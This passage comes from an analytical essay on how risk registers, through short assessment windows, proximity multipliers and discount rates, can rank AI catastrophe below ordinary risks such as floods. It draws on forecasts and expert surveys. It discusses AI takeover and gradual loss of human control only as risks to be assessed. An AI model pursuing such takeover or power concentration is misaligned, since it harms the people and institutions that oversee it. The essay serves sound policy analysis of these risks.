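| Five years | £0.3bn | £6.2bn | £1.8bn |
| Ten years | £9.6bn | £191bn | £3.4bn |

With the shorter consequence window, the AI catastrophe ranks below the flood at five years as well as at two. The largest figure for AI is more than 6,000 times the smallest, although both are for the same catastrophe.

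### Which AI harms each window excludes

A short assessment window mostly excludes decisive catastrophes. If AI systems capable of a takeover are still some years away, a takeover would fall outside a two-year window and perhaps a five-year one. The length of the consequence window hardly matters, because most of the harm would come soon after the takeover.

For accumulative harm, the consequence window is often the bigger problem. If the ministry in the earlier example starts using AI to draft its rules next year, that decision falls inside any assessment window. The decision might save money and cause no harm in its first year, with the loss coming perhaps fifteen years later. An assessor who counted only two years of consequences would record it as a benefit.

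Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 is even harder to capture in a risk register. The final cyberattack falls outside a short assessment window. The years of decline before the attack aren't consequences of it, so extending the consequence window wouldn't include them.

One way round this is to start from a period of exposure instead of a sudden event. Logan and colleagues apply their two periods to a toxin, where τ is how long people are exposed and η is how long afterwards researchers watch for cancer. In their hypothetical example, 14 days of exposure leads to a 25% chance of cancer within one year, 30% within five and 95% within ten. The risk is well defined even though nothing dramatic happens during the exposure. An assessor could treat reliance on AI in the same way and ask what five years of growing dependence would do over the following twenty. Nobody has measured that relationship as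 researchers measure the effects of a toxin, so the answer would rest on judgement, but the question would at least account for harm that builds slowly.

The assessment period can also affect which protective measures look best. Logan and colleagues note that a measure may be preferable in the short term but harmful in the long term. Letting an AI system run a power grid might reduce blackouts for several years while the engineers who could run it by hand retire.

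### How much do such choices change a ranking?

Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, tested this on a set of six invented risks. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the paper in 2023. The risks, labelled A to F, differ in probability and in how many people they would kill, and Boyd and Wilson ranked them by expected deaths. They then varied four assumptions:

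- the time horizon, which was either one year or 50 years
- the discount rate, which reduces the weight of harm for every year that passes before it happens, and was either 0% or 3%
- the scenario, which was either a challenging case or the worst case
- the decision rule for turning the estimates into priorities

In a summary that Boyd wrote with Wilson, they report that the priority order changed in 7 of 8 analyses.

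The length of the assessment window affects how much the discount rate matters. At a discount rate of 3%, a death one year from now counts for 97% of a death today, and a death 50 years from now counts for 23%. The rate therefore makes almost no difference over one year and a large difference over 50, so an official who chooses a short window has largely decided how to treat future deaths, even without considering the discount rate.

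The result shows that a ranking can depend on choices that most readers of a register never see. Boyd and Wilson argue that governments should debate these choices in public before ranking any risks. The result isn't an error rate for real registers, because Boyd and Wilson chose the six risks to illustrate the problem, and a different six might have kept their order more often. The 7 in 8 figure also covers all the assumptions together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the time horizon.

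In their other main finding, Boyd and Wilson estimate that several existential risks have higher expected harm than all the risks that national assessments commonly include, even over a single year and counting only people alive today. If that is right, a short window would not by itself rank those risks below the others, and the bigger problem is that assessors never enter them in the register. In the running example, the AI catastrophe starts at 0.02% a year and has half the flood's expected loss in the first year. If it started above 0.04%, it would be the larger risk over any window. Both the example and Boyd and Wilson's estimate depend on probabilities that nobody can check against experience.

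Official advice sometimes favours much longer horizons. According to a 2023 report by Kevin Kohler, cited by Boyd and Wilson, the European Commission recommends that national assessments ideally look at least 25 to 35 years ahead.

### The same experts over two years and ten

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how the window affects people's judgements about real risks. In August and September 2025, the Forum surveyed over 1,300 people from business, universities, governments and other organisations about 33 global risks. For one question, they estimated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk over two years and over ten, from 1 (low) to 7 (high). The Forum averaged the answers and ranked the risks.

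"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over two years, with an average of 3.50, and 5th over ten years, with an average of 5.28. No other risk rose as many places. Several others that build slowly also climbed, while the top short-term risk fell:

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26 | 2 |
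| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
| Natural resource shortages | 17 | 6 |
| Geoeconomic confrontation (such as sanctions and trade wars) | 1 | 19 |

The two rankings come from the same survey, so a change in public mood or in the choice of respondents can't explain the difference. Respondents expected most risks to become more severe, but that alone would have raised the scores without changing the order. An organisation would put AI near the bottom of its priorities if it used the two-year list, but near the top if it used the ten-year list.

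Other results complicate this. The survey also asked people to pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and AI came 8th, well above its place over two years. If only the length of the window mattered, AI should have ranked lowest over the shortest period. The form of the question is a likely reason. Votes from just 4% of respondents were enough to put AI 8th, whereas an average over everyone gives a worried minority much less influence. In a separate survey, the Forum asked business leaders in 116 economies for the five biggest threats to their own country over two years. AI came first in three countries and among the top five in 20.

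The categories may also overlap. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either saw AI risks as "relatively distant" or treated them as part of more current risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. Misinformation ranked 2nd over two years. If respondents were thinking of AI-generated propaganda when they rated it, that ranking already includes some of their concern about AI.

The survey also can't replace a risk register. According to the World Economic Forum's account of its method, respondents rated severity and gave no separate probability, so their answers can't be used to calculate an expected loss. They had no common scenario to rate, so one person might have taken "adverse outcomes" to mean widespread unemployment and another a war started by software. Averaging the scores has the same flaw as averaging the categories of a matrix. No one is responsible for acting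 on the results either. The survey is good evidence that the same group will rank risks very differently over two years and over ten, but it can't show which ranking is right.

The Forum warns that even without very rapid progress in AI, there could be "a creeping, structural shift of power from humans to AI" over the next decade. Respondents who are asked about the next two years have little reason to think about that shift.

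### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are closer to what a register needs, because they give the probability of a defined event by a set date. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* covers a 2022 tournament whose participants included superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. The second period is about ten times as long as the first, but the probability is 213 times as high, so they expected the yearly risk to rise.

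*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of the world's population dying within five years because of AI. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. A register that stopped at 2030 would include less than a tenth of the risk up to 2050 and would put the catastrophe in the lowest British likelihood band. If progress by 2030 is rapid, the forecast probability by that year rises to 1%, on the boundary between the second and third bands.

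These forecasts rise much less steeply than the running example. Under slow progress, they imply an average risk of about 0.05% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.02% a year after that. The cumulative figure therefore grows mostly because it covers more years, and there is no sign of a yearly risk that keeps doubling. (Differences between median forecasts are only a rough guide to yearly probabilities, since the median expert may differ from one date to another.) A short window would still leave out most of the risk, but the example exaggerates how suddenly that risk would appear in later editions of a register.

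Other experts think a catastrophe could happen within a short assessment window. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 areas of AI risk. For 18 of those areas, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. On the British scale, that is a likelihood score of at least 4.

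The gap between this and the 0.08% forecast is partly due to different definitions of catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the MIT study, published in June 2026, counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100bn in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A costly series of cyberattacks could meet that definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires roughly 800 million deaths. A five-year register could therefore rate many AI risks highly and still give the worst of them its lowest likelihood score.

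## How proximity scores act as a discount rate

A proximity score records how soon assessors expect a risk to cause harm, often as near, middle or far, alongside its likelihood and impact. A short assessment window leaves distant harm out of a risk's rating altogether, while a proximity score includes it but may give it less weight. Some organisations use the score only to schedule their response. Others use it to order risks that are otherwise tied, or factor it into the priority itself, which can place a distant catastrophe below much smaller risks.

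### How guidance uses time

PRINCE2, a British project management method, includes proximity in its approach to risk. ProjectEngineer's *The Risk Management Approach in PRINCE2* explains that a project defines proximity separately from the scales for probability and severity, because the severity of a risk depends on when in the project it occurs. A supplier's bankruptcy, for example, could ruin a project in its first month but barely matter in its last. Keeping proximity separate helps managers time their response without changing a risk's score.

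The UK Government's Orange Book bases the level of a risk on its likelihood and consequences, and lists time only among other things to consider. It leaves detailed procedures to each department, so two departments could both follow it and rank the same distant risk differently.

*Continuous Risk Management Guidebook* (Dorofee, Walker and colleagues, 1996) comes from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre sponsored by the US Department of Defense. One of its methods uses time to break ties. A project sorts its risks by exposure, which combines impact and probability, putting the nearest first when several have the same exposure. The project then keeps roughly the top 20%.

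Dorofee and colleagues' sample list has 40 risks, 11 of them with high exposure. Keeping strictly to the top 20% would leave eight risks and drop three of the high-exposure ones, including both marked "far-term". They tell managers to check for this, and on their sample form they put the cutoff at 27.5%, which keeps all 11. So a tie-break can push a distant risk off the list, but mainly when managers apply the cutoff mechanically.

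Time has more influence in an older version of NASA's software engineering handbook, which defines risks as immediate if they will occur within 30 days, near-term if within 90, and far-term after that. Staff combine this timeframe with the exposure grade to set a priority, so a far-term risk could rank below a smaller near-term one, although NASA gives no formula. The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, developed a prototype for NASA's strategic risks that also adds timeframe to a five-by-five rating of likelihood and consequence.

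Some corporate risk guidance also considers velocity, or how quickly a risk takes effect. COSO, an American group that publishes such guidance, lists it among the criteria for prioritising risks. Velocity is useful for planning an emergency response, because a fast event leaves little time to react. But using it to rank risks gives sudden ones more weight than gradual ones, however near either is. Growing dependence on AI would get a low velocity score even if it had already begun and the eventual loss would be enormous.

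### Multiplying by proximity

Event Organisation Guide's *Risk Management* notes that including proximity would make the risk matrix three-dimensional. The simplest way to combine three scores into one is to multiply them. Suppose the government in the running example multiplies each risk's score by 3 if the harm is near, 2 if it is in the middle and 1 if it is far. These multipliers are invented, like the rest of the example.

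Over a ten-year horizon, the flood and the AI catastrophe both scored 20. The assessors rate the flood as near because it is equally likely every year. They rate the AI catastrophe as far because about three quarters of its ten-year probability falls in years nine and ten. With proximity included, the flood scores 60 and the AI catastrophe scores 20, although the AI catastrophe's expected loss is still 57 times the flood's.

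Using proximity only to break ties would also have put the flood first. Since risk matrices produce many ties, even this mild use of proximity can decide much of a ranking.

Proximity multipliers can also reverse the ranking of risks whose likelihood and impact scores differ greatly. A far risk rated 5, the maximum, for both likelihood and impact has a score of 25. A near risk rated 3 for both, with a proximity multiplier of 3, has a score of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and ranks higher. If each step on either scale represents roughly a fivefold increase, the far risk is about 5⁴ = 625 times as large. Multiplying by a third ordinal scale makes the result even harder to interpret.

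A register that also has a short assessment window penalises distant risks twice. Over five years, the flood scored 16 and the AI catastrophe 10, partly because most of the AI risk lay outside the window. The multipliers widen the gap to 48 against 10, again because most of the AI risk is further off.

The meaning of "near" is also unclear for a risk with no fixed date. The assessors called the flood near because it could happen this year, but the AI catastrophe could too. They might instead ask when each event becomes more likely than not to have happened. That is year 17 for the flood and year 12 for the AI catastrophe, which would make the AI catastrophe nearer.

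Gradual harm is even harder to date. NASA's risk management rules, *NPR 8000.4C*, let staff treat a risk as an existing "issue" once its undesired consequences have occurred. Gradual loss of control could count as both an existing issue and a far-term risk.

### The discount rate behind a multiplier

At a yearly discount rate of r, harm that arrives in t years has a weight of

w = 1 / (1 + r)ᵗ

Rearranging this gives the rate that a proximity multiplier implies:

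r = (1/w)^(1/t) − 1

A far risk gets a multiplier of 1 where a near risk gets 3, so its weight is one third. For harm ten years away, the implied rate is 3^(1/10) − 1, or 11.6% a year. The same weight implies a different rate for every date:

| Years until harm | Discount rate implied by a weight of one third |
|---|---|
| 6 | 20.1% |
| 10 | 11.6% |
| 20 | 5.6% |
| 32 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 2.2% |

At a discount rate of 3.5%, harm ten years away would keep 71% of its weight, and would fall to a third only after about 32 years. Beyond that point, the multiplier gives harm more weight than the discount rate would, because it treats harm in 50 years the same as harm in ten, while the discount rate would keep reducing the weight. The multiplier is most severe just past the cutoff. If "far" starts at five years, moving the expected date from just under five years to just over halves the weight of the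 harm, from two thirds to one third.

Cutoffs designed for projects would be much worse in a national register. Dorofee and colleagues give an example in which "far-term" means more than 180 days away. That is sensible for a software project that will finish next year. If a government combined that cutoff with a weight of one third, it would discount harm half a year away at 800% a year.

These rates hold only if a risk's score is proportional to its expected loss, which is rarely true. In the ten-year comparison, the flood should rank first only if discounting cuts the AI catastrophe's expected loss by a factor of 57. Even if all the AI losses came at the end of year ten and the flood were not discounted, that would take a rate of about 50% a year. Much of this discount comes from the matrix, which had already scored the two risks equally despite the 57-fold difference.

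Whether distant harm should count for less at all is a separate and disputed question. Someone who proposes the labels "near" and "far" may not realise that they have chosen a discount rate, though they would have to defend a rate of 11.6% if they proposed it explicitly.

### When someone has to act

A far-off risk can need attention now if the protection against it takes a long time to put in place. Guides differ on whether a risk's timeframe should reflect this. MITRE, a US non-profit that advises the government on technology, defines the timeframe as the time during which a risk would affect the project. Dorofee and colleagues define it as the period in which someone must act to reduce the risk. NASA's software handbook uses both meanings, setting the timeframe by when the risk will occur but describing "shifting the timeframe" as changing when action must be taken.

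A risk's category can depend on whether proximity counts the time left to act or only the time until the effects. In Dorofee and colleagues' sample criteria, a risk is near-term if the project must act on it, or will feel its effects, within 90 days. A catastrophe ten years away could therefore be near-term if the only effective safeguard took almost ten years to build.

The time that a protective measure takes to work once someone starts it is its lead time. The slack is how long they can afford to wait:

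slack = time until harm − lead time

Project managers already use the idea for ordinary tasks. Dorofee and colleagues recommend charts that show each activity's latest start date and slack.

Two organisations can face the same harm on the same date with very different slack. The computer date failure of January 2038 is about 11 years away. An office that can install an update in an afternoon has almost 11 years of slack, while a water company that needs nine years to replace its control equipment has about two. A proximity score based on the date of the harm would be the same for both, even though the water company needs to start planning much sooner.

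Early action sometimes helps on much shorter timescales too. Dorofee and colleagues describe a US defence programme in which new equipment could have made an aircraft too heavy. The manager learned of the risk early enough to justify funding for an early start on the design, which avoided a year's delay.

The AI catastrophe has no single date, so the government has to decide how much risk it will accept before a safeguard is ready. Suppose the safeguard takes six years to develop. If the government accepts a 5% chance that the catastrophe comes first, it needs the safeguard by about the end of year eight, which leaves two years of slack. If it accepts only 1%, it needs the safeguard during year six, and a programme started today would finish slightly late.

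Lead time should also include the time it takes to notice the problem, agree on a response and find the money. If that takes two years, a six-year programme has a lead time of eight years, and the government that would otherwise have had two years of slack has none.

### Does updating the register solve the problem?

As with a short window, the main defence of a low proximity score is that assessors can raise it when they update the register. In the meantime, the organisation can spend its money on more pressing risks.

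Official guidance does tell organisations to keep watching the risks they set aside. *Risk and Critical Thinking* (2024), a set of slides from NASA's Safety and Mission Assurance Directorate, has a "watch" category for risks that don't need immediate measures. Staff must define triggers for action and set a time to review the risk. The UK Government's Orange Book similarly recommends early warning indicators and agreed triggers for quickly telling the board about significant issues.

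Whether this works depends on where the organisation sets the trigger. Suppose the government waits to start a six-year programme until the five-year likelihood of the AI catastrophe reaches the 5% to 25% band. The likelihood is 0.62% today and roughly doubles each year, reaching 4.9% after three years and 9.6% after four. With annual reviews, the programme would therefore start after four years and finish at the end of year ten.

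Proximity multipliers could delay the start further. After four years, the AI catastrophe scores 4 × 5 = 20. Even if the assessors have moved it from "far" to "middle" by then, its total is 4 × 5 × 2 = 40, still below the flood's 48. It overtakes the flood only after six years, when its five-year likelihood has passed 25% and its total reaches 5 × 5 × 2 = 50. If the assessors still rate it "far", it can't overtake the flood, because its highest possible total is 25.

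| When the six-year programme starts | When the safeguard is ready | Chance that the catastrophe comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | End of year 6 | 1.3% |
| When the five-year likelihood reaches 5% to 25% | End of year 10 | 19% |
| When AI overtakes the flood despite the multipliers | End of year 12 | 62% |

In the last two rows, the assessors update the register every year and make no mistakes about the probabilities. The response still starts late because the trigger doesn't account for how long the response will take. A probability that doubles every year grows 64-fold during a six-year programme, so the trigger has to be 64 times lower than the level at which the government wants to be protected. To be ready by the time the five-year likelihood reached 5%, the government would have had to start when the likelihood was about 0.08%. That is in the lowest British band, and in this example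 the likelihood was at that level three years ago.

A fixed threshold can have the same flaw in ordinary projects. Dorofee and colleagues suggest that managers choose a level of exposure and only watch a risk until it reaches that level. The same level might apply to a problem that takes a week to fix and to one that takes years. But their planning worksheet also allows a date as the trigger for a backup plan. A government could set a date for starting its main response too, by working out when it needs the safeguard and subtracting the lead time.

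The *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) describes a related tool, the "burn-down schedule", which sets out how fast a risk should fall as work proceeds. A space project that depends on new technology might begin with a high risk of missing its launch date, but its plan would require that risk to be acceptable by a particular design review. If it isn't, managers know they are behind while they still have time to respond. The same approach could reveal a late start on a slow-building AI risk, provided that someone had first put the risk in the register and planned a response.

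### When it is reasonable to wait

Updating works well when the response is quick. If the safeguard took six months instead of six years, the government could wait four years and still have less than a 0.5% chance of the catastrophe coming first. Waiting would also have advantages. The yearly probability might stop rising, in which case the money would have been better spent elsewhere, and a safeguard designed for today's AI systems might not work on later ones.

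The government would also need a warning it could recognise. For example, it might test AI systems for an ability they would have to develop well before they could carry out a takeover, and start work when a system passes. This helps only if the gap between passing the test and being able to carry out a takeover is longer than the lead time. Accumulative harm may never produce such a clear signal.

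The same AI risk can need both quick and slow responses. A company might be able to withdraw a faulty AI system within hours, so it can reasonably wait for evidence of a fault. A ministry that has stopped training people to draft its rules would need years to rebuild that expertise. If the register gives the whole risk one proximity score, the quick response can make it seem safe to postpone the slow one.

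## Whether distant risks should count for less

Governments have official rules for how much less to count distant benefits, because they must compare projects whose benefits arrive in different decades. Britain's Treasury sets a discount rate in the *Green Book*, its manual for judging public spending. The University of York (2026) reported in November that the government had cut this rate from 3.5% to 3% a year. Giving harm ten years away a third of the weight of near harm implies a much higher rate, 11.6% a year.

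In the running example, a 3% discount rate cuts the AI catastrophe's ten-year expected loss from £191bn to £147bn and the flood's from £3.4bn to £2.9bn. The AI catastrophe's expected loss is still about 51 times the flood's. Ordinary government discounting therefore can't justify ranking the AI risk below the flood, though there are other reasons for giving distant risks less weight.

### Impatience and growing wealth

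The Treasury's rate comes from a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + μg + L

The cut followed an independent review. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, proposed new values for the terms and added one for rare disasters:

| Term | Meaning | Old value | Proposed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ (delta) | Preference for having benefits sooner | 0.5% | 0.5% |
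| μ (mu) | How fast an extra pound loses value as people get richer | 1 | 1.25 |
| g | Yearly growth in consumption per person | 2% | 1.5% |
| L | Allowance for catastrophes and other risks | 1% | 1%, for a different reason |
| R | Adjustment for rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| r | Discount rate | 3.5% | 3%, after rounding |

The first term, pure time preference, gives less weight to people's welfare only because it comes later. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) notes that at 0.5% a year, welfare 139 years from now counts half as much as welfare today. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, considers any rate above zero hard to justify morally. The economist Kenneth Arrow defended a positive rate because he thought a rate of zero would ask too much of people. He calculated that, under certain assumptions, it would oblige them to save more than two thirds of their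 income for later generations.

Arrow's result is a good reason to limit how much one generation must sacrifice, but a weaker reason to count a death in 2036 for less than a death today. The dispute hardly matters for most registers, because an annual discount rate of 0.5% reduces the weight of harm ten years away by only 5%.

The wealth term, μg, is usually larger. If people will be richer in future, an extra pound will do less for them than it does for people now. With the proposed values, people in ten years will be 16% richer, and an extra pound will be worth as much to them as about 83p is to people now.

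But that assumes the economy keeps growing. If an AI catastrophe halved people's incomes, an extra pound would be worth about £1.97 to the survivors, so the same formula would give the harm more weight than if it happened today. AI could also make people much richer than the Treasury expects, which would strengthen the wealth argument as applied to ordinary projects, but a safeguard against catastrophe is most useful if that growth doesn't happen.

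The wealth argument is also weaker for deaths than for money. The Treasury has discounted health benefits at 1.5% instead of 3.5% because it considers the wealth effect irrelevant to them. Freeman and Groom would use one rate for everything but let the monetary value of health rise by about 2% a year, which has almost the same effect.

### Discounting for catastrophe

L originally allowed for the chance that a disaster would wipe out a project's benefits. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives the example of natural disasters unconnected with the project, and adds a small premium because most projects do better when the economy does. Other estimates of the catastrophe risk alone are much lower than 1%. According to Oxera, the Stern Review of climate economics used 0.1% a year, which implies about a 90% chance that society survives a century.

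Some discounting on these grounds makes sense. If a nuclear war destroyed the country in 2030, an AI safeguard due in 2033 would be worthless. But a government deciding whether to prevent an AI catastrophe shouldn't include that catastrophe in L. If it did, a higher chance of catastrophe would become a reason to spend less on prevention.

Freeman and Groom keep L at 1% but treat it as a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy. They also subtract 0.5 percentage points from the discount rate because the possibility of a severe shock gives society a reason to save. Previously, the risk of disaster had only raised the rate.

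For projects that pay off mainly in very bad times, which they call "social insurance", they recommend a rate of 1.5%. Their examples include pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. They don't list AI safeguards, but a safeguard that prevents an economic collapse fits the description. A department would need the Treasury's permission to use the lower rate. Both proposed rates fall by half a percentage point after 30 years, which gives these weights:

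| Years until harm | Standard rate | Social insurance rate | Proximity weight of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 86% | 33% |
| 30 | 41% | 64% | 33% |
| 50 | 25% | 52% | 33% |

Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Freeman and Groom advise against relying on any standard discount rate for projects big enough to change the growth of the whole economy, as an AI catastrophe would. They recommend analysing the effects on welfare directly instead.

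### When the forecast is uncertain

Low confidence in a forecast doesn't make the risk less probable. Long-range forecasts are often poor, and an official might mistakenly give a distant risk a low rating for that reason. The assessor who believed that the five-year probability of an AI catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10% should use the average of the plausible values. If 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally plausible, that average is 3.7%, which is nearly four times the middle estimate and raises the expected loss from £10bn to £37bn. The average is so much higher because a small estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high.

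A more reasonable argument for counting distant risks for less is that dramatic predictions tend to be exaggerated. An assessor who believes this might cut a 10% forecast to 5%, and colleagues could then challenge the size of the cut. If the register also marks the risk down for being distant, it may be correcting for the same exaggeration twice.

The economist Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) is about an extreme form of uncertainty, in which the probability distribution of losses has a fat tail. This means that extreme losses become rarer only slowly as they get larger. For example, a loss above £10bn might have a 1% chance, with the chance falling tenfold each time the loss grows tenfold. Losses between £10bn and £100bn then add £0.23bn to the expected loss, as does every later tenfold band, so the total is infinite unless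 something caps the size of the loss. With a thin tail, such as that of a bell curve, the largest losses are so improbable that they add almost nothing.

Weitzman argued that having little data on extreme climate change itself produces a fat tail, because analysts must estimate how widely outcomes vary as well as the average. He combined this with a common assumption in economics, that the value of an extra pound rises without limit as people approach destitution. Together, these imply that society should be willing to pay an unlimited amount to avoid the worst outcomes, a result he called the "dismal theorem". He concluded that cost-benefit results can depend on how the analyst treats extreme cases, but he didn't recommend unlimited spending.

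William Nordhaus replied, in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including that assumption about destitution. Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), showed that limiting the value of an extra pound makes the justified spending finite, and that this spending can then be higher for a thin tail than for a fat one. He also pointed out that society faces several possible catastrophes and can't spend most of its income on each.

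These are strong objections to the infinite result, but even a finite fat tail would be a problem for risk registers, because much of the expected loss from AI could lie beyond the reasonable worst case that British assessors rate. Nobody has enough data to show whether AI losses have a fat tail.

### The value of waiting

Waiting can save money because the government may learn that it doesn't need a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs £10bn, and there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. If it is, a catastrophe costing £1,000bn will follow unless the safeguard is in place. Two years of research would show whether the danger is real.

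Building the safeguard now costs £10bn. If nothing can go wrong during the research, waiting has an expected cost of only £0.5bn, because the government will build the safeguard only in the 5% of cases where it needs it. But if the danger is real, the catastrophe might become unavoidable before the research ends:

| Chance that a real danger becomes unavoidable during the two years | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
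|---|---|---|
| 0% | £0.5bn | Wait |
| 10% | £5.5bn | Wait |
| 30% | £15.4bn | Build now |

The two choices cost the same at about 19%. Economists call this kind of reasoning real options analysis, and Freeman and Groom recommend it over standard discounting for irreversible outcomes such as extinction or "lock-in".

Irreversibility can also count against acting early, since the government can't recover £10bn spent on a useless safeguard. It may therefore prefer a cheap measure that lets it change its decision later. The ministry that uses AI to draft its rules could keep training a small group of people to draft them by hand. This would cost little and would preserve the skills the ministry would need to stop relying on AI if the fears proved correct.

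Waiting is also useful only if someone does the research. A government that puts a risk on a long-term list and doesn't study it will know little more about it in two years, while dependence on AI may have grown.

### Present harms and future ones

In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk and argued that they benefit technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

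Some critics make the more practical argument that time and research money are limited. An algorithm that wrongly denies people welfare payments is harming identifiable people now, and its owners can test whether a fix has worked. There is no comparable way to test whether money spent on preventing an AI takeover in 2040 has worked.

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replies that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He compares the editorial with the treatment of engineers who warned that cold weather could damage the seals on the space shuttle Challenger. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Because wrongly dismissing an existential risk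 could do so much harm, Price argues that those who want to set it aside need a much stronger case than those who want to investigate it.

An obvious objection to Price's principle is that anyone could demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Price accepts that the principle must rely on expert judgement, but says that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are far from tiny. The principle is persuasive about which risks deserve investigation, but it doesn't settle how to divide a budget between a possible catastrophe and a harm already occurring. His suggested safety benchmark, no more than about one serious accident in ten million flights, is also hard to apply to AI, which has no obvious equivalent of a flight.

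Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose that people focused on short-term risks and people focused on long-term risks both use ordinary risk management. They point out that chemical companies can deal with spills while planning for long-term changes that threaten their whole business. Governments could similarly tackle biased algorithms while taking proportionate steps against existential risks. If the two sides put their estimates in a common format, they could argue about whether one risk is receiving too much weight. They might even agree to acknowledge extinction risk but tolerate it for now.

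Sætra and Danaher suggest a risk matrix as the common format, which is a poor choice for this dispute. In their example, runaway AI has a low likelihood and very high impact, while bias has an extremely high likelihood and lower impact. Matrices are prone to ranking such pairs in the wrong order. Sætra and Danaher also concede that a matrix probably won't persuade critics who see talk of existential risk as a political tactic. Some of those critics object to the idea that anyone can measure these risks objectively.

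Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about existential risk from AI makes people less worried about its present harms. In their survey experiments with over 10,000 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), it made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Officials with a fixed budget may still have to choose between addressing catastrophic risks and present harms.

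The two camps also overlap more than their arguments suggest. Sætra and Danaher quote the law professor Ryan Calo as saying that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by worsening inequality and damaging the integrity of information. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis starts from the same kinds of harm. A government that reduced these harms now would address a present problem and perhaps also an early stage of a future catastrophe.

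### Are these risks distant at all?

The arguments so far assume that the harm is far away, which many specialists doubt. In the MIT study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

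For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The main scenario was "business as usual", in which governments and organisations continue their existing practices but take no further measures against AI risks. In another, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The average probabilities of catastrophe for four of the risks were:

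| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

Slow-building risks do not look distant in these results. Even with pragmatic measures, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%. Three of those five usually develop gradually: concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

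The study's definition of "catastrophic" starts at a million deaths or $100bn in losses and covers very different outcomes. The full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, has ten categories of harm, and experts used the highest level reached in any of them. One expert might therefore have been thinking of a costly series of frauds, and another of a permanent dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10bn, but raised it because some risks already do more damage than that every year. Even $100bn is less than a tenth of the cost of the AI catastrophe in the running example.

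The probabilities may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and few had a record of accurate forecasting. Each rated only the fields they knew, and they might be especially worried about those fields. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. However, Saeri and colleagues note that their scale may make sudden security failures easier to imagine than gradual social change, which could have lowered the ratings of slow-building risks.

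The 18 probabilities also can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks overlap and nobody asked the experts how likely it was that at least one would occur. But even if every figure were ten times too high, many of these risks would still have a 1% to 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, which is too soon to call them distant.

### When forecasts differ by twenty years

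Much of the disagreement about timing comes from uncertainty over when AI will reach certain abilities. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

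AI developers give much earlier dates for similar milestones. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

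None of these forecasts is about a catastrophe, and they aren't directly comparable. Legg's milestone is less demanding, and the Institute's panel answered in April and May, before AI solved several famous mathematical problems that autumn. Developers know more about unreleased systems, but they also gain from high expectations.

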